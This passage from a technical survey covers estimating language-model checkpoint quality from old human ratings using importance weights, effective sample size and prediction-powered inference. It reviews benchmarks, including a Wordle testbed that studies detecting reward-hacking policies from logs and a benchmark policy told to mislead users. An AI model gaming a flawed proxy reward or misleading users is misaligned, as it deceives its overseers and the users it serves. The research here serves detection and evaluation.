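$$P\big(\theta\in[L_t,U_t]\text{ for every }t\big)\ge1-\alpha,$$

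so the team may stop whenever it likes.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) constructs such sequences for importance-weighted data with outcomes between 0 and 1. The policy that generates the data may change in response to earlier outcomes, as when a team rates responses from successive checkpoints. For PPI, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) adds together a sequence for the mean proxy score and one for the mean residual. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) instead uses e-values, measures of evidence that a tester can keep multiplying together as data arrive.

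Choosing which responses to rate reduces the number of human labels these methods need. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) send raters more of the cases where human verdicts are hard to predict. On Chatbot Arena data, they needed about 870 human labels for an interval of width 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

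*COINS* (2026) contrasts confidence sequences, which usually track one quantity as new observations come in, with methods that reuse one sample at every stage. When the old labels are fixed, the data stay the same and the target changes with each checkpoint, so splitting the error rate between checkpoints is suitable. If new ratings also arrive, a team can run a confidence sequence for each checkpoint, using that checkpoint's share of the error rate.

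Some of these methods have another advantage, even for a fixed set of labels. The guarantees of Waudby-Smith and colleagues hold at every sample size without a bound on the weights, so the validity of their intervals doesn't depend on the sample containing the largest ones. This works because a weighted rating $WY$ is never negative. Missing large values can make its average too low, so the average supports a lower limit on quality, $\theta$. Likewise, the average of $W(1-Y)$ supports a lower limit on $1-\theta$, and hence an upper limit on $\theta$.

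In the case where every weight is 0.5 and raters accepted 60% of the old responses, the two averages are 0.3 and 0.2. Even with unlimited labels of this kind, the interval would run from 0.3 to 0.8. That is exactly the range of possible values, depending on how people would rate the one response nobody has seen.

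## Pooling labels from several earlier checkpoints

Teams usually pay for ratings in batches during training, so the old ratings come from several checkpoints. Let batch $k$ contain $n_k$ ratings of responses from checkpoint $\pi_k$, and let $a_k=n_k/n$ be its share of all $n$ ratings. A team can estimate the correction from each batch separately and average the results, or it can treat all the ratings as one sample from a mixture of checkpoints. Both methods are unbiased if the batch sizes and the checkpoints don't depend on the ratings.

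### Separate estimates, combined by precision

With $W_k=\pi/\pi_k$ for the sequence ratio to checkpoint $k$, each batch gives its own correction, the average of $W_k(Y-f)$ over its labels. Any average of these corrections is unbiased if its coefficients add up to 1 and were fixed in advance. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of $W_k(Y-f)$ in batch $k$, the coefficients with the smallest variance are

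$$\gamma_k=\frac{n_k/\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j n_j/\sigma_j^2}.$$

Counting every label equally can give a much higher variance than precision weighting. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two possible actions, no proxy, and one observation from each of two old policies, one close to the new policy and one far from it. Counting both observations equally gives a variance of 64.27. Discarding the distant policy's observation lowers the variance to 4.27, and precision weighting, which gives that observation a coefficient of 0.02, lowers it to 4.19.

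In practice, the team has to estimate $\sigma_k^2$, which is risky with long responses. A batch whose weights have collapsed has a tiny sample variance, so the formula gives it a large coefficient. The worst batch then dominates the average and pulls the estimate back to the proxy average. It is safer to set the coefficients without using the ratings, for example in proportion to $n_ke^{-2\,\text{KL}_k}$, with the KL divergence from each labelled checkpoint estimated from the fresh responses.

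A fixed rule needs no estimates. Owen and Zhou (2019), in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*, give the $k$-th of several successive estimates a weight proportional to $\sqrt k$. They prove that the variance is at most 9/8 of the optimum if the variance of the $k$-th estimate falls like $k^{-y}$, with $y$ between 0 and 1. Sequence ratios probably break this condition, because their variance can grow exponentially with the distance between checkpoints. With ten batches, the oldest would get over 4% of the total weight, which is far too much for a batch with a variance in the thousands.

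### One weight with every labelled checkpoint in the denominator

The alternative is to divide by the average probability that the labelled checkpoints gave the response:

$$W_{\text{mix}}(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_k a_k\,\pi_k(y\mid x)}.$$

Veach and Guibas introduced this weighting in 1995 as the balance heuristic. The correction is the average of $W_{\text{mix}}(Y-f)$ over all $n$ labels, whichever batch they came from. For a fixed prompt, with $r$ again the mean residual of a response, its expected value is

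$$\sum_k a_k\sum_y\pi_k(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_j a_j\pi_j(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

The sum over batches cancels the denominator, just as $\pi_0$ cancelled when there was only one batch.

Dividing through by $\pi$ shows how the mixture weight relates to the separate ratios:

$$\frac{1}{W_{\text{mix}}}=\sum_k\frac{a_k}{W_k}.$$

Suppose two batches are the same size, and a response has a likelihood ratio of 100 relative to the older checkpoint and 2 relative to the newer one. Its mixture weight is $1/(0.5/100+0.5/2)\approx 3.9$. This is much closer to 2 than to 100 because the newer checkpoint generates the response fairly often, so the pooled labels include enough examples of it.

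The mixture weight can reduce the noise. Suppose each batch has 1,000 labels and the current checkpoint writes this response 2% of the time, so the weights on it should add up to 40. The newer batch contains it about ten times, but the older batch has only an 18% chance of containing it. With separate ratios and equal coefficients, the weights add up to about 20 if the older batch lacks the response and 120 if it has one copy. With the mixture weight, the totals in those two cases are about 39 and 43.

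The mixture also needs less overlap than separate estimates do. Each response the current checkpoint can write must be possible under at least one labelled checkpoint, rather than under all of them. If the team sampled its first batch with a top-p cut-off and a later batch without one, the first batch contributes zero to the denominator for responses the cut-off excluded.

### Which method is more precise

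Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture weight never has a higher variance than equal counting with separate ratios. They found no such ordering between the mixture and precision weighting. In their two-action example, the mixture has a variance of 12.43, about three times that of precision weighting. On three classification datasets, precision weighting did better when the old policies differed greatly, and the mixture did better when they were similar.

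Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, show that if the proxy equals the mean rating of every response, the mixture weight has the smallest variance of any unbiased weighting, including those that treat batches differently. With such a proxy, the only noise left in the correction is disagreement between raters. That noise is the same for a given text whichever checkpoint wrote it, so there is no reason to give one batch's rating of the text more weight than another's.

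Real judges are less accurate, and then there is room for improvement. Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, add control variates to the mixture estimate. Over the pooled labels, $\pi_k/\pi_{\text{mix}}$ should average 1 for every $k$, where $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixture in the denominator. The correction becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_i\left[W_{\text{mix},i}\,(Y_i-f_i)+\sum_k\alpha_k\left(1-\frac{\pi_k(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_i\mid x_i)}\right)\right].$$

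The extra terms have mean zero, and their coefficients $\alpha_k$ are estimated by cross-fitting. In large samples, this version is at least as precise as the plain mixture with the same proxy. In the two-action example, where ratings have no noise, the best coefficients reduce the variance to zero. With a million simulated observations and no proxy, the relative error was 0.020%, compared with 0.054% for precision weighting. Huh and Seo did not study how stable the coefficients are in small samples, which matters for a team with a few hundred labels.

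### What the denominator costs

The team has to score every labelled response under every labelled checkpoint, so it must keep all those checkpoints. Five batches of 200 require 5,000 response probabilities. The sampling software has already recorded 1,000 of them, leaving 4,000 to compute. Each new checkpoint to be evaluated then requires 1,000 more, the same as with separate ratios. Adding a sixth labelled batch of 200 requires 1,000 scores for the new responses under the five old checkpoints and 1,000 for the old responses under the new one. The number of scores grows with the square of the number of batches, but scoring a response is usually far cheaper than having a person rate it.

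The probabilities are too small to add directly. With $\ell_k=\log a_k+\log\pi_k(y\mid x)$ and $m$ for the largest $\ell_k$, the stable formula is

$$\log W_{\text{mix}}=\log\pi(y\mid x)-m-\log\sum_k e^{\ell_k-m}.$$

The largest term in the sum is 1, so the sum can't round to zero.

The mixture has to average the checkpoints' probabilities for whole responses. If one checkpoint gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1, the mixture probability of the pair is $(0.81+0.01)/2=0.41$. Averaging at each token gives $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, which is the probability under a model that switches checkpoints at random between tokens, and the labelled responses were not generated that way.

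### A small batch of new labels

Suppose a share $a$ of the labels comes from the current checkpoint itself. The denominator is then at least $a\,\pi(y\mid x)$, so

$$W_{\text{mix}}\le\frac1a.$$

If 5% of the labels are new, no weight can exceed 20. Unlike clipping the weights at 20, including new labels keeps the estimate unbiased, because they cover responses that the old ones lack. *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling* (2024) calls this approach "defensive" estimation, following Owen.

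The second moment of the weights is also at most $1/a$, so the true ESS is at least $na$, the number of new labels. How much the old labels add depends on the overlap. The table assumes 380 old labels, 20 new ones and log-normal ratios.

| KL from old to current checkpoint (nats) | ESS, new labels only | ESS, separate estimates | ESS, mixture weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 71 | 105 |
| 2 | 20 | 27 | 56 |
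| 5 | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 22 |

At 1 nat, the mixture gives a considerably more precise estimate from the same labels than the best combination of separate estimates. The old batch covers the responses that both checkpoints produce and the new batch covers the rest, so the old batch doesn't have to estimate the whole correction alone.

At 10 nats, 380 old ratings are worth about two new ones. Nearly all the old labels have weights close to zero and nearly all the new ones close to 20, so the result is almost ordinary PPI with 20 labels. That estimate is noisy, but it is centred on the right value, unlike a heavily clipped one. How many new labels are worth buying depends on their price.

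The bound applies only to the checkpoint that wrote the new responses. For a later checkpoint $\pi'$, the bound becomes $1/a$ times $\pi'/\pi$, so it loosens as training continues.

Putting $\pi$ in the denominator without collecting new labels gives the relative weights described earlier as a kind of flattening. The formula and the cap of 20 are the same as with new labels. But at a KL of 5 nats, the new labels in the table account for 71% of the total weight. Without them, the weights on the old labels average only 0.30, so about 70% of the correction is missing if residuals are unrelated to the weights. Ackermann and colleagues used such weights to retrain their reward models, and they leave preference data from other policies to later work.

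*Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (Montenegro, Mansutti et al., 2025) also deliberately uses weights with a share of $\pi$ in the denominator, to estimate training gradients. This share shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the bias it causes disappears in large samples. The proof assumes a fixed limit on the second moment of the ordinary weights, and that limit could be extremely large for long responses.

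### Checkpoints in between

A team may have saved dozens of checkpoints between the labelled one and the current one. Each step between neighbours has a mild ratio, so it might seem helpful to go through them one at a time. But for an intermediate checkpoint $\pi_m$,

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}=\frac{\pi}{\pi_m}\times\frac{\pi_m}{\pi_0}.$$

The intermediate probability cancels, so each response gets the same weight $W$ as before. Capping each factor separately would change the weight, but only by adding bias.

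Labels from the intermediate checkpoint give a much larger ESS than labels from the start. If the KL grows with the square of the distance and is 4 nats between the first and last checkpoints, it is 1 nat between the halfway checkpoint and the last. By the log-normal formula, 400 labels from the halfway checkpoint have an ESS of 54, compared with 0.13 for 400 labels from the first.

Older batches soon add little in training too. In *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on data from the latest two, four or eight rounds. Using four rounds gave most of the gain, and neither separate ratios nor mixture weights was consistently better. Their method also clips ratios and reuses outdated reward estimates, so the result is only a rough guide to estimating a mean.

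### When earlier ratings affected later batches

The mixture can make the first batch's weights depend on that batch's own ratings, a problem that separate ratios avoid. This happens if the second labelled checkpoint was trained on those ratings, because the mixture includes that checkpoint's probabilities in the first batch's weights.

In the earlier case, raters accept every response with probability one half and the proxy always gives 0.5. Training on the first batch produces $\pi_2$ by making accepted responses 20% more likely and rejected ones 20% less likely. We then evaluate a checkpoint identical to $\pi_1$ with two equal batches. An accepted response in the first batch has weight $1/(0.5+0.5\times1.2)=0.91$, and a rejected one has weight $1/(0.5+0.5\times0.8)=1.11$. The mean weighted residual is −0.05 in the first batch and zero in the second, so the estimate is 0.475 instead of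 0.5. Separate ratios with fixed coefficients would give 0.5 on average.

Montenegro and colleagues (2025) call this "cross-time" bias and avoid it by using fixed coefficients for each batch. Fixed coefficients don't remove the bias that comes from training the current checkpoint on the labels. Held-out prompts prevent both biases and make the mixture safe to use.

Choosing batch sizes based on earlier ratings can cause a similar bias, even if nobody trains on the labels. Suppose a team rates 100 responses and orders 300 more only if the first result looks bad. Let all the weights be 1, and let the first average be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low with equal probability. If it is too high, the team stops and keeps the whole error. If it is too low, the extra labels dilute the error to about −0.0125. On average, the estimate is about 0.019 too high. A team can avoid this bias by fixing the schedule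 in advance, or by ordering a batch when the KL passes a limit, since the KL doesn't depend on the held-out ratings.

Adaptive collection also works if each label's weight uses only what was known when the team collected it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that uses earlier votes to choose which two models to compare next. The method divides each residual by the probability that the platform would choose that pair at that point. Each term then still has the right mean given the past, and a central limit theorem for such sequences gives valid large-sample intervals. The method requires a total number of comparisons fixed in advance and a minimum selection probability for every pair. For checkpoints, separate ratios also give each term the right mean given the past, whereas a mixture denominator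 includes policies that did not exist when raters saw the first responses.

### When the raters or guidelines changed

Sargent and colleagues also assume that the distribution of human preferences stays the same over time. Pooling checkpoints needs the corresponding assumption, that every batch would have given a response the same rating on average. If the raters of batch $k$ were more generous by $d_k$, the mixture estimate is too high by

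$$\sum_k d_k\,a_k\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[W_{\text{mix}}],$$

where $d_k$ is multiplied by the share of the total weight that batch $k$ carries.

That share changes as the model changes. With 380 old and 20 new labels, suppose the old raters scored 0.05 higher than the new ones would have. The old labels carry 81% of the weight at a KL of 1 nat and 29% at 5 nats, so the error falls from 0.040 to 0.014. A developer who compared the two estimates would see a false decline in quality of 0.026.

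The team can detect a large change in rating by having the current raters rescore a few old responses. If two raters disagree on 30% of accept-or-reject verdicts, about 30 rescored responses are enough to put a shift of 0.2 in the acceptance rate two standard errors from zero. A shift of 0.05 takes about 480, which may be more labels than the team has. Subtracting the average shift fully corrects the old labels only if the change affected all kinds of response equally. If new guidelines penalise padding, the team has to measure the shift on padded answers separately, because those answers have the largest weights.

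A team that reports the mixture can still use the separate estimates as a check. Each batch estimates the same correction, so two batches without extreme weights should agree within their standard errors. If they don't, the raters may have changed, or one of the recorded probabilities may be wrong.

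## What tests on language models found

Few studies have applied sequence ratios to real language-model responses and checked the estimates against measured values. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports a large benchmark of this kind. Its authors drew 5,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena conversations and had five policies answer each one. Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt served as $\pi_0$. The other four policies were:

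- the same model and prompt with a new random seed
- the same model with a system prompt telling it to imagine parallel universes and choose the answer that most improves the user's life
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
- the original model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

The tests used 4,961 prompts, after 39 were dropped because some probabilities were missing or inconsistent. GPT-5 stood in for the human raters and scored every response from 0 to 100, and these scores were rescaled to between 0 and 1. GPT-4.1 nano, which is about 16 times cheaper, supplied the proxy scores from the same instructions. The share of responses with GPT-5 scores available to the estimators ranged from 5% to 100%, and the number of prompts ranged from 500 to about 5,000. Each of the 13 estimators ran 50 times in each setting, for a total of 16,250 runs.

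### How many labels survived

| Policy | ESS, raw weights | ESS, stabilised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identical model | 26.2% | 99.0% |
| Changed system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Misleading instructions | 0.4% | 84.6% |

When the two models were identical, inexact probabilities from a commercial hosting service were enough to cut the ESS to 26%, as mentioned earlier. By the log-normal formula, this loss corresponds to an error of about 1.2 nats per response.

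These errors explain only part of the drop in ESS in the other rows. If they were equally large there and unrelated to the true ratios, removing them would multiply the ESS by about four, to between 1.5% and 2.7%. Changing the system prompt made nearly all the old responses useless, even though the model's parameters stayed the same. With GPT-5 scores for 5% of the responses, or 248 labels, an ESS of 0.6% is equivalent to one or two labels.

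The raw ESS figures may even be too high. The larger model's weights ranged from about $10^{-130}$ to about 100, and weights that vary this much usually give an ESS close to 1 label out of 4,961, or 0.02%. The reported ESS of 0.7% is about 35 labels, so something may have limited the largest weights, perhaps a cap in the software.

Temperature is another possible source of error. All five policies sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Because they used no top-p cut-off, the paper treats the service's probabilities as exact, but they are exact only if the service also applied the temperature when it scored the text. The error from a wrong temperature would cancel in the likelihood ratio for the identical model but not for the other three.

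Many teams could not repeat this test on the models they use. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not return the probability of a given text for their chat models, and it identifies only one reliable service among those that host open models. A developer with its own checkpoints doesn't have this problem.

### Ranking, error and intervals

The table shows six of the 13 estimators. Most of the others are versions that add or drop response length as an input, and two combine several estimators. The error and interval columns leave out the policy with misleading instructions.

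| Method | Pairs in the right order | Best policy identified | Typical error | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses, raw judge scores | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 | 0% |
| Fresh responses, recalibrated scores with length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 | 86% |
| Self-normalised weights | 38.3% | 8.7% | 0.160 | 98% |
| Stabilised weights | 47.1% | 19.0% | 0.025 | 99% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 46.3% | 0.046 | 99% |
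| Doubly robust, stabilised weights with length | 94.1% | 87.7% | 0.026 | 99% |

Fresh responses accounted for most of the ranking accuracy. The cheap judge ordered 91% of the pairs correctly without any labels, and recalibrating its scores against GPT-5's added 3.5 percentage points. Even a very good method would make some mistakes, because one of the ten pairs consists of two identical models whose averages differ only by chance.

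Self-normalised weighting scored 38%, below the roughly 50% that purely random errors would give, which suggests a systematic error. One possible cause is response length. Ratios are usually less extreme for short responses, so the heaviest weights probably fall on prompts with short answers. If those answers score well, a bad policy can rank highest.

The intervals around the raw judge scores never contained the true value because they did not account for the judge's bias. After recalibration, they contained it 86% of the time. They were still too narrow because the recalibration depends on a limited number of labels. Resampling the labels, refitting the calibrator each time and correcting for its bias raised coverage to about 95%.

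The weighted methods had high interval coverage because their intervals were very wide. The paper's interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the interval misses the true value, so lower is better. With quality measured from 0 to 1, the average interval score was 0.57 for stabilised weights and 0.06 for recalibrated fresh responses.

The benchmark's doubly robust rows do not test importance-weighted PPI. PPI weights the difference between an actual label and its prediction, $W(Y-f)$, and none of the 13 estimators does this with GPT-5's scores. The doubly robust estimators use $W(R-\hat q)$, where $R$ and $\hat q$ are both predictions of GPT-5's score from the cheap judge's score. The two predictions differ only because the calibrator behind $\hat q$ was fitted without the labels in the fold it was predicting. Their difference is therefore small by design, and the estimate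 stays close to the one from fresh responses alone unless huge weights magnify that difference. The benchmark's ESS figures apply directly to importance-weighted PPI, but its comparison between doubly robust and fresh-response estimates does not.

The benchmark also shows how much bias can remain when old labels are used without reweighting. The calibrator was fitted to GPT-5's scores of the original policy's responses, then checked against GPT-5's scores of each new policy's responses. The mean residual was indistinguishable from zero for the identical model, the changed prompt and the larger model, so these three policies needed no weights. It was −0.31 for the policy with misleading instructions, which did need weights but had the lowest raw effective sample size (ESS) in the table.

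### The lower bound on the standard error

Stabilised weights were expected to work because their effective sample size (ESS) was above 80%, but they failed. The paper argues that the old policy rarely writes the kind of response that the new one favours, which limits precision no matter how even the weights are. It supports this with a lower bound on the standard error.

The bound starts from the floor that disagreement between raters puts under the variance, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W^2\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,y)]/n$. Let $T$ be a set of responses that includes a share $\alpha$ of what $\pi$ writes and a share $\beta$ of what $\pi_0$ writes. Let $\sigma_T^2$ be the smallest rating variance of any response in $T$. Ignoring everything outside $T$ can only lower the floor, so

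$$\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_0}(WY)\;\ge\;\sigma_T^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[W^2\mathbf 1_T\big].$$

Within $T$, the weight is $\alpha/\beta$ times $W_T$, the ratio of the two policies after each is rescaled to add up to 1 on $T$. The second moment of $W_T$ under the rescaled $\pi_0$ is $1+\chi^2_T$, where $\chi^2_T$ is zero if the two rescaled policies are the same. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[W^2\mathbf 1_T\big]=\beta\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^2(1+\chi^2_T)=\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}(1+\chi^2_T),$$

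and the standard error is at least

$$\frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt n}\times\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta}\times\sqrt{1+\chi^2_T}.$$

The middle factor is the overlap penalty, which grows as the old policy generates fewer responses in $T$. The last factor measures how unequal the weights are inside $T$.

The paper defines $T$ by average log-probability per token under the new policy. $T$ contains every response except those with a lower average than 90% of the new policy's own responses, so $\alpha$ is 0.9. The paper reports $\beta$ and the combined inflation of the standard error. If that inflation is the product of the overlap penalty and the effect of unequal weights, dividing it by the overlap penalty gives the part due to unequal weights.

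| Policy | $\beta$ | Reported inflation | Overlap penalty | Left for unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical model | 79.6% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Changed system prompt | 49.4% | 60.5 | 1.3 | 47 |
| Larger model | 19.0% | 23.8 | 2.1 | 12 |
| Misleading instructions | 25.6% | 37.6 | 1.8 | 21 |

For the larger model, the overlap penalty is $0.9/\sqrt{0.19}$, which accounts for a factor of about 2 in the reported inflation of 24. The remaining factor of 12 comes from unequal weights. Squaring it and taking the reciprocal gives an ESS of about 0.7% inside $T$, the same as the raw ESS for the whole sample. The changed prompt has the best overlap of the three altered policies but the largest inflation. Most of the inflation in the paper's own figures comes from the concentration of weights, although the paper states that the problem is overlap and not concentration.

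The measure of overlap is also rough. An identical model should have 90% of its responses in $T$, but the measured share was 79.6%, a gap far outside sampling error. Membership in $T$ is also a poor guide to a response's weight. If the new policy makes each of 300 tokens 5% less likely, the average log-probability per token falls by only 0.05 nats, so the response may well stay in $T$, even though its weight is $0.95^{300}$, about one in five million.

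The bound also does not apply to the stabilised estimate. It concerns the exact ratio $W$ multiplied by a noisy rating, whereas the benchmark multiplied modified weights by recalibrated judge scores. The judge ran at temperature 0, so a given response has essentially no rating noise. The bound also cannot be calculated in points of quality, because GPT-5 did not score any response twice and there is therefore no estimate of $\sigma_T$.

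A simulation in the same paper better supports the broader claim that old responses are little use once long texts diverge. It used sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, computed the ratios exactly, and made quality depend only on the first token. For medium and large policy changes, the error of the weighted estimate grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5 as the sequences got longer, while the error with fresh responses stayed near 0.01. Exact probabilities therefore don't prevent the collapse, because the later tokens add noise to the weights even though they don't affect quality.

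### Weights too equal to tell the policies apart

The results for stabilised weights fit a simpler explanation, which is that stabilising makes the weights nearly equal. It replaces each likelihood ratio with a smoothed value that depends on the judge's score. With nearly equal weights, the estimate is close to the average score of the old responses, whichever policy the team wants to evaluate.

The ESS limits how far the estimate can move from that average. For weights with mean 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n/\text{ESS}-1}$. The weighted average minus the ordinary average is the covariance between weights and scores, so

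$$\left|\frac1n\sum_i W_iR_i-\bar R\right|\;\le\;\operatorname{sd}(R)\sqrt{\frac{n}{\text{ESS}}-1}.$$

For the changed prompt, the ESS is 95.4%, so √(1/0.954 − 1) is about 0.22. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimate can differ from the old policy's average by at most 0.22 × 0.15 = 0.033.

The paper puts the true quality of the policy with misleading instructions at about 0.48, against about 0.75 for the others. Weighting can shift the mean score by at most √(1/ESS − 1) standard deviations, which is 0.43 for this policy's ESS of 84.6%. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.75 can't have a standard deviation above 0.433, so no set of weights with that ESS could bring the estimate below about 0.56, which is still too high. With realistic scores, the estimate would stay much closer to 0.75.

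This also explains why stabilised weights had one of the smallest errors in the benchmark but ranked the policies almost at random. The error column covers only policies whose quality was close to the original's, so reporting the original's average for all of them is quite accurate but doesn't show which one is better. When a method raises the ESS from 0.6% to 95% without new labels, a team should check whether the method's estimates still change with the policy.

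### A Wordle test with exact ratios

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) avoids noisy probabilities by using a very small set of actions. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, plays Wordle, in which the player has up to six guesses at a secret word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere. The model can choose from only 156 words, few enough to compute the exact probability of every guess.

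The author logged 2,000 games from one policy, with 15% random exploration so that every word kept a probability of at least about 0.001. The proxy score gives too much credit for yellow tiles, while the true score rewards solving the word quickly. A policy counts as reward hacking if its proxy score rises and its true score falls. The author multiplied the likelihood ratios over all the guesses in a game and used self-normalised weights to estimate each new policy's mean proxy score. Each policy then played games so that the author could measure its actual mean proxy score.

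| Policy | How it learned | ESS as a share of games | Estimated score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drift | Reinforcement learning | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 |
| Rewarded by the flawed proxy, no hacking | Reinforcement learning | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Degraded | Copying its own high-proxy games | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Genuine improver | Copying a good player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
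| Hacker, lightly trained | Copying a scripted hacker | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacker that solves more games | Copying a scripted hacker | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Severe hacker | Copying a scripted hacker | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The author decided in advance to trust estimates only when the ESS was at least 0.05. The estimates for the three policies that passed were off by about 0.01, although a second estimate for the mild drift was slightly higher, at 0.413. Exact sequence ratios can therefore work on a language model when the policies are close and a response involves only a few choices. Below the threshold, the errors ranged from zero to 0.12. The estimate for the severe hacker happened to be right, but no one could have used the logged games to tell it apart from the estimate that was off by 0.12.

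For the hacker that solves more games, the reported figures also show that the logs contained hardly any games of the kind it plays. The average weight should have been 1. It can be at most the largest weight times the ESS share, because the sum of squared weights is at most the largest weight times the sum of the weights. The largest weight was 63.9, and the ESS share was below 0.005 because it rounded to 0.00, so the average weight was below 0.32.

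A large change in behaviour lowers the ESS whether or not people would like the change, because the weights are calculated from two probabilities, without ratings. All three hackers had an ESS of 0.00, but the improver's was only 0.03 even though it solved words faster and had a higher true score, so a collapse in ESS should not be treated as a sign of hacking. The degraded policy passed the threshold despite being worse than the original on both scores.

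Differences in training method may explain the pattern at least as well as hacking does. Both policies with an ESS near one half were trained by reinforcement learning, and all the others by supervised learning on example games. Seven attempts to produce a hacker by reinforcement learning had failed, so the hackers had to be trained on scripted examples. A hacker that emerged gradually during reinforcement learning might have stayed closer to the logged policy.

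The author also compared the hacker that solves more games with a harmless policy whose weights had nearly the same variance. None of the six statistics computed from the logs met the criterion set in advance, which was to track the gap between proxy and true score clearly more closely than it tracked weight variance. The ESS separated the two policies perfectly across 20 subsets of the games. But when variances are equal, the ESS can differ substantially only if the average weights differ, so the missing games probably explain this result too.

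One other measure did line up with the categories, the share of a policy's guesses to which the logged policy gave only about the minimum probability. This share was at most 5% for the harmless policies, 12% for the degraded one and 15% to 16% for the hackers. The paper presents this as a candidate pattern, not a detector. A harmless policy that favored unusual words would presumably look like a hacker by this measure, but nobody has tested this.

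All the ESS results come from a single seed, one logged policy and one flawed proxy. Another result in the study shows why repeats matter. The author first classified one policy as a hacker because its true score appeared to fall by 0.051, but withdrew the classification after two repeats of the same training recipe gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002.

### Effective sample size between nearby checkpoints

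Asynchronous training is the closest match to the checkpoints of a single run. In it, one set of machines generates responses with a slightly outdated copy of the model while another set updates the newest copy. The training software needs the likelihood ratio between the two copies anyway, so it can track the ESS without extra computation.

Huang and colleagues compute the ESS from uncapped sequence ratios, although they cap the weights at 8 in the training updates. In the run mentioned earlier, on competition maths with responses ten updates old, the ESS fell gradually before it collapsed. The KL divergence between the copies then rose sharply and accuracy dropped. They saw the same pattern with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths, with responses twelve updates old. Even without delay, the ESS can be smaller than the batch size, which they attribute partly to differences between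 the sampling and training software.

Whether old responses are still usable depends on how far the updates have moved the policy, so the number of updates is a poor guide. Huang and colleagues also tried multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the current ESS to its value without delay, so that a fall to a quarter of the normal ESS halves the learning rate. Combined with a change that reduces noise in the gradient, this kept the ESS high at the same ten-update delay. However, human ratings are often hundreds of updates old, and none of these runs measured the ESS of one fixed set of responses over that many updates.

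A much higher ESS in another paper may reflect a different definition. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) compute ESS from token ratios, treating every token in the batch as a separate observation. They point out that response length by itself doesn't lower this ESS, because the ratios aren't multiplied along a response. This definition suits their purpose of capping each token's weight in a training update.

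The token-level effective sample size (ESS) can be badly misleading for estimating human ratings, because only the sequence-level ESS measures the effective number of ratings left after weighting. If the second moment of each token ratio is 1.001, the token ESS is 99.9%. If the ratios are also independent, the sequence ESS is $1.001^{-1000}$, or 37%, for 1,000-token responses and about 0.005% for 10,000-token responses.

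### The missing combination

None of these studies combines human ratings, successive checkpoints of one training run and exact sequence ratios. *Causal Judge Evaluation* uses a strong model as the rater, its ratios are noisy, and its policies differ by prompt or model size. The Wordle ratios are exact, but the game's rules set the score and a response is at most six words. The asynchronous runs have neighbouring checkpoints, but the researchers used the weights to train the model, not to estimate its quality. Of the studies described earlier, Xiang and colleagues had human votes but compared different models. Ackermann and colleagues reweighted old labels during a training run, but the labels came from a reward model and the weights were almost equal.

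Cost is a likely reason, because checking an estimate requires the current checkpoint's true average rating. Researchers can get that only by paying people to rate its responses, which is the expense the method is supposed to avoid. Estimating the average with a standard error of 0.01 takes up to 2,500 accept-or-reject ratings, more than six times the 400 old labels in the running example.

A cheaper test would keep a strong model as the rater and have it rate responses from saved checkpoints of one training run, whose log-probabilities the researchers can reproduce exactly. They could then compare weighted and unweighted PPI at increasing distances from the labelled checkpoint to see where the weights stop helping. This test would not measure how much human raters disagree about the same response.

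## Correcting without full-sequence weights

Once the sequence weights have collapsed, a team can still correct the proxy by paying for ratings of the current checkpoint's own responses, weighting the old ratings by the judge's score alone, or matching old responses to new ones by content. The last two methods cost almost nothing, but they rely on assumptions about the judge's errors that weighting by the exact ratio doesn't need.

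### New ratings of the current checkpoint

The simplest replacement is ordinary PPI with new labels. The team already has fresh responses for the proxy average, so it only has to send a random sample of them to raters. The estimate is then unbiased at any output length and doesn't require token probabilities or overlap. However, it is noisy when a small budget covers only a few ratings.

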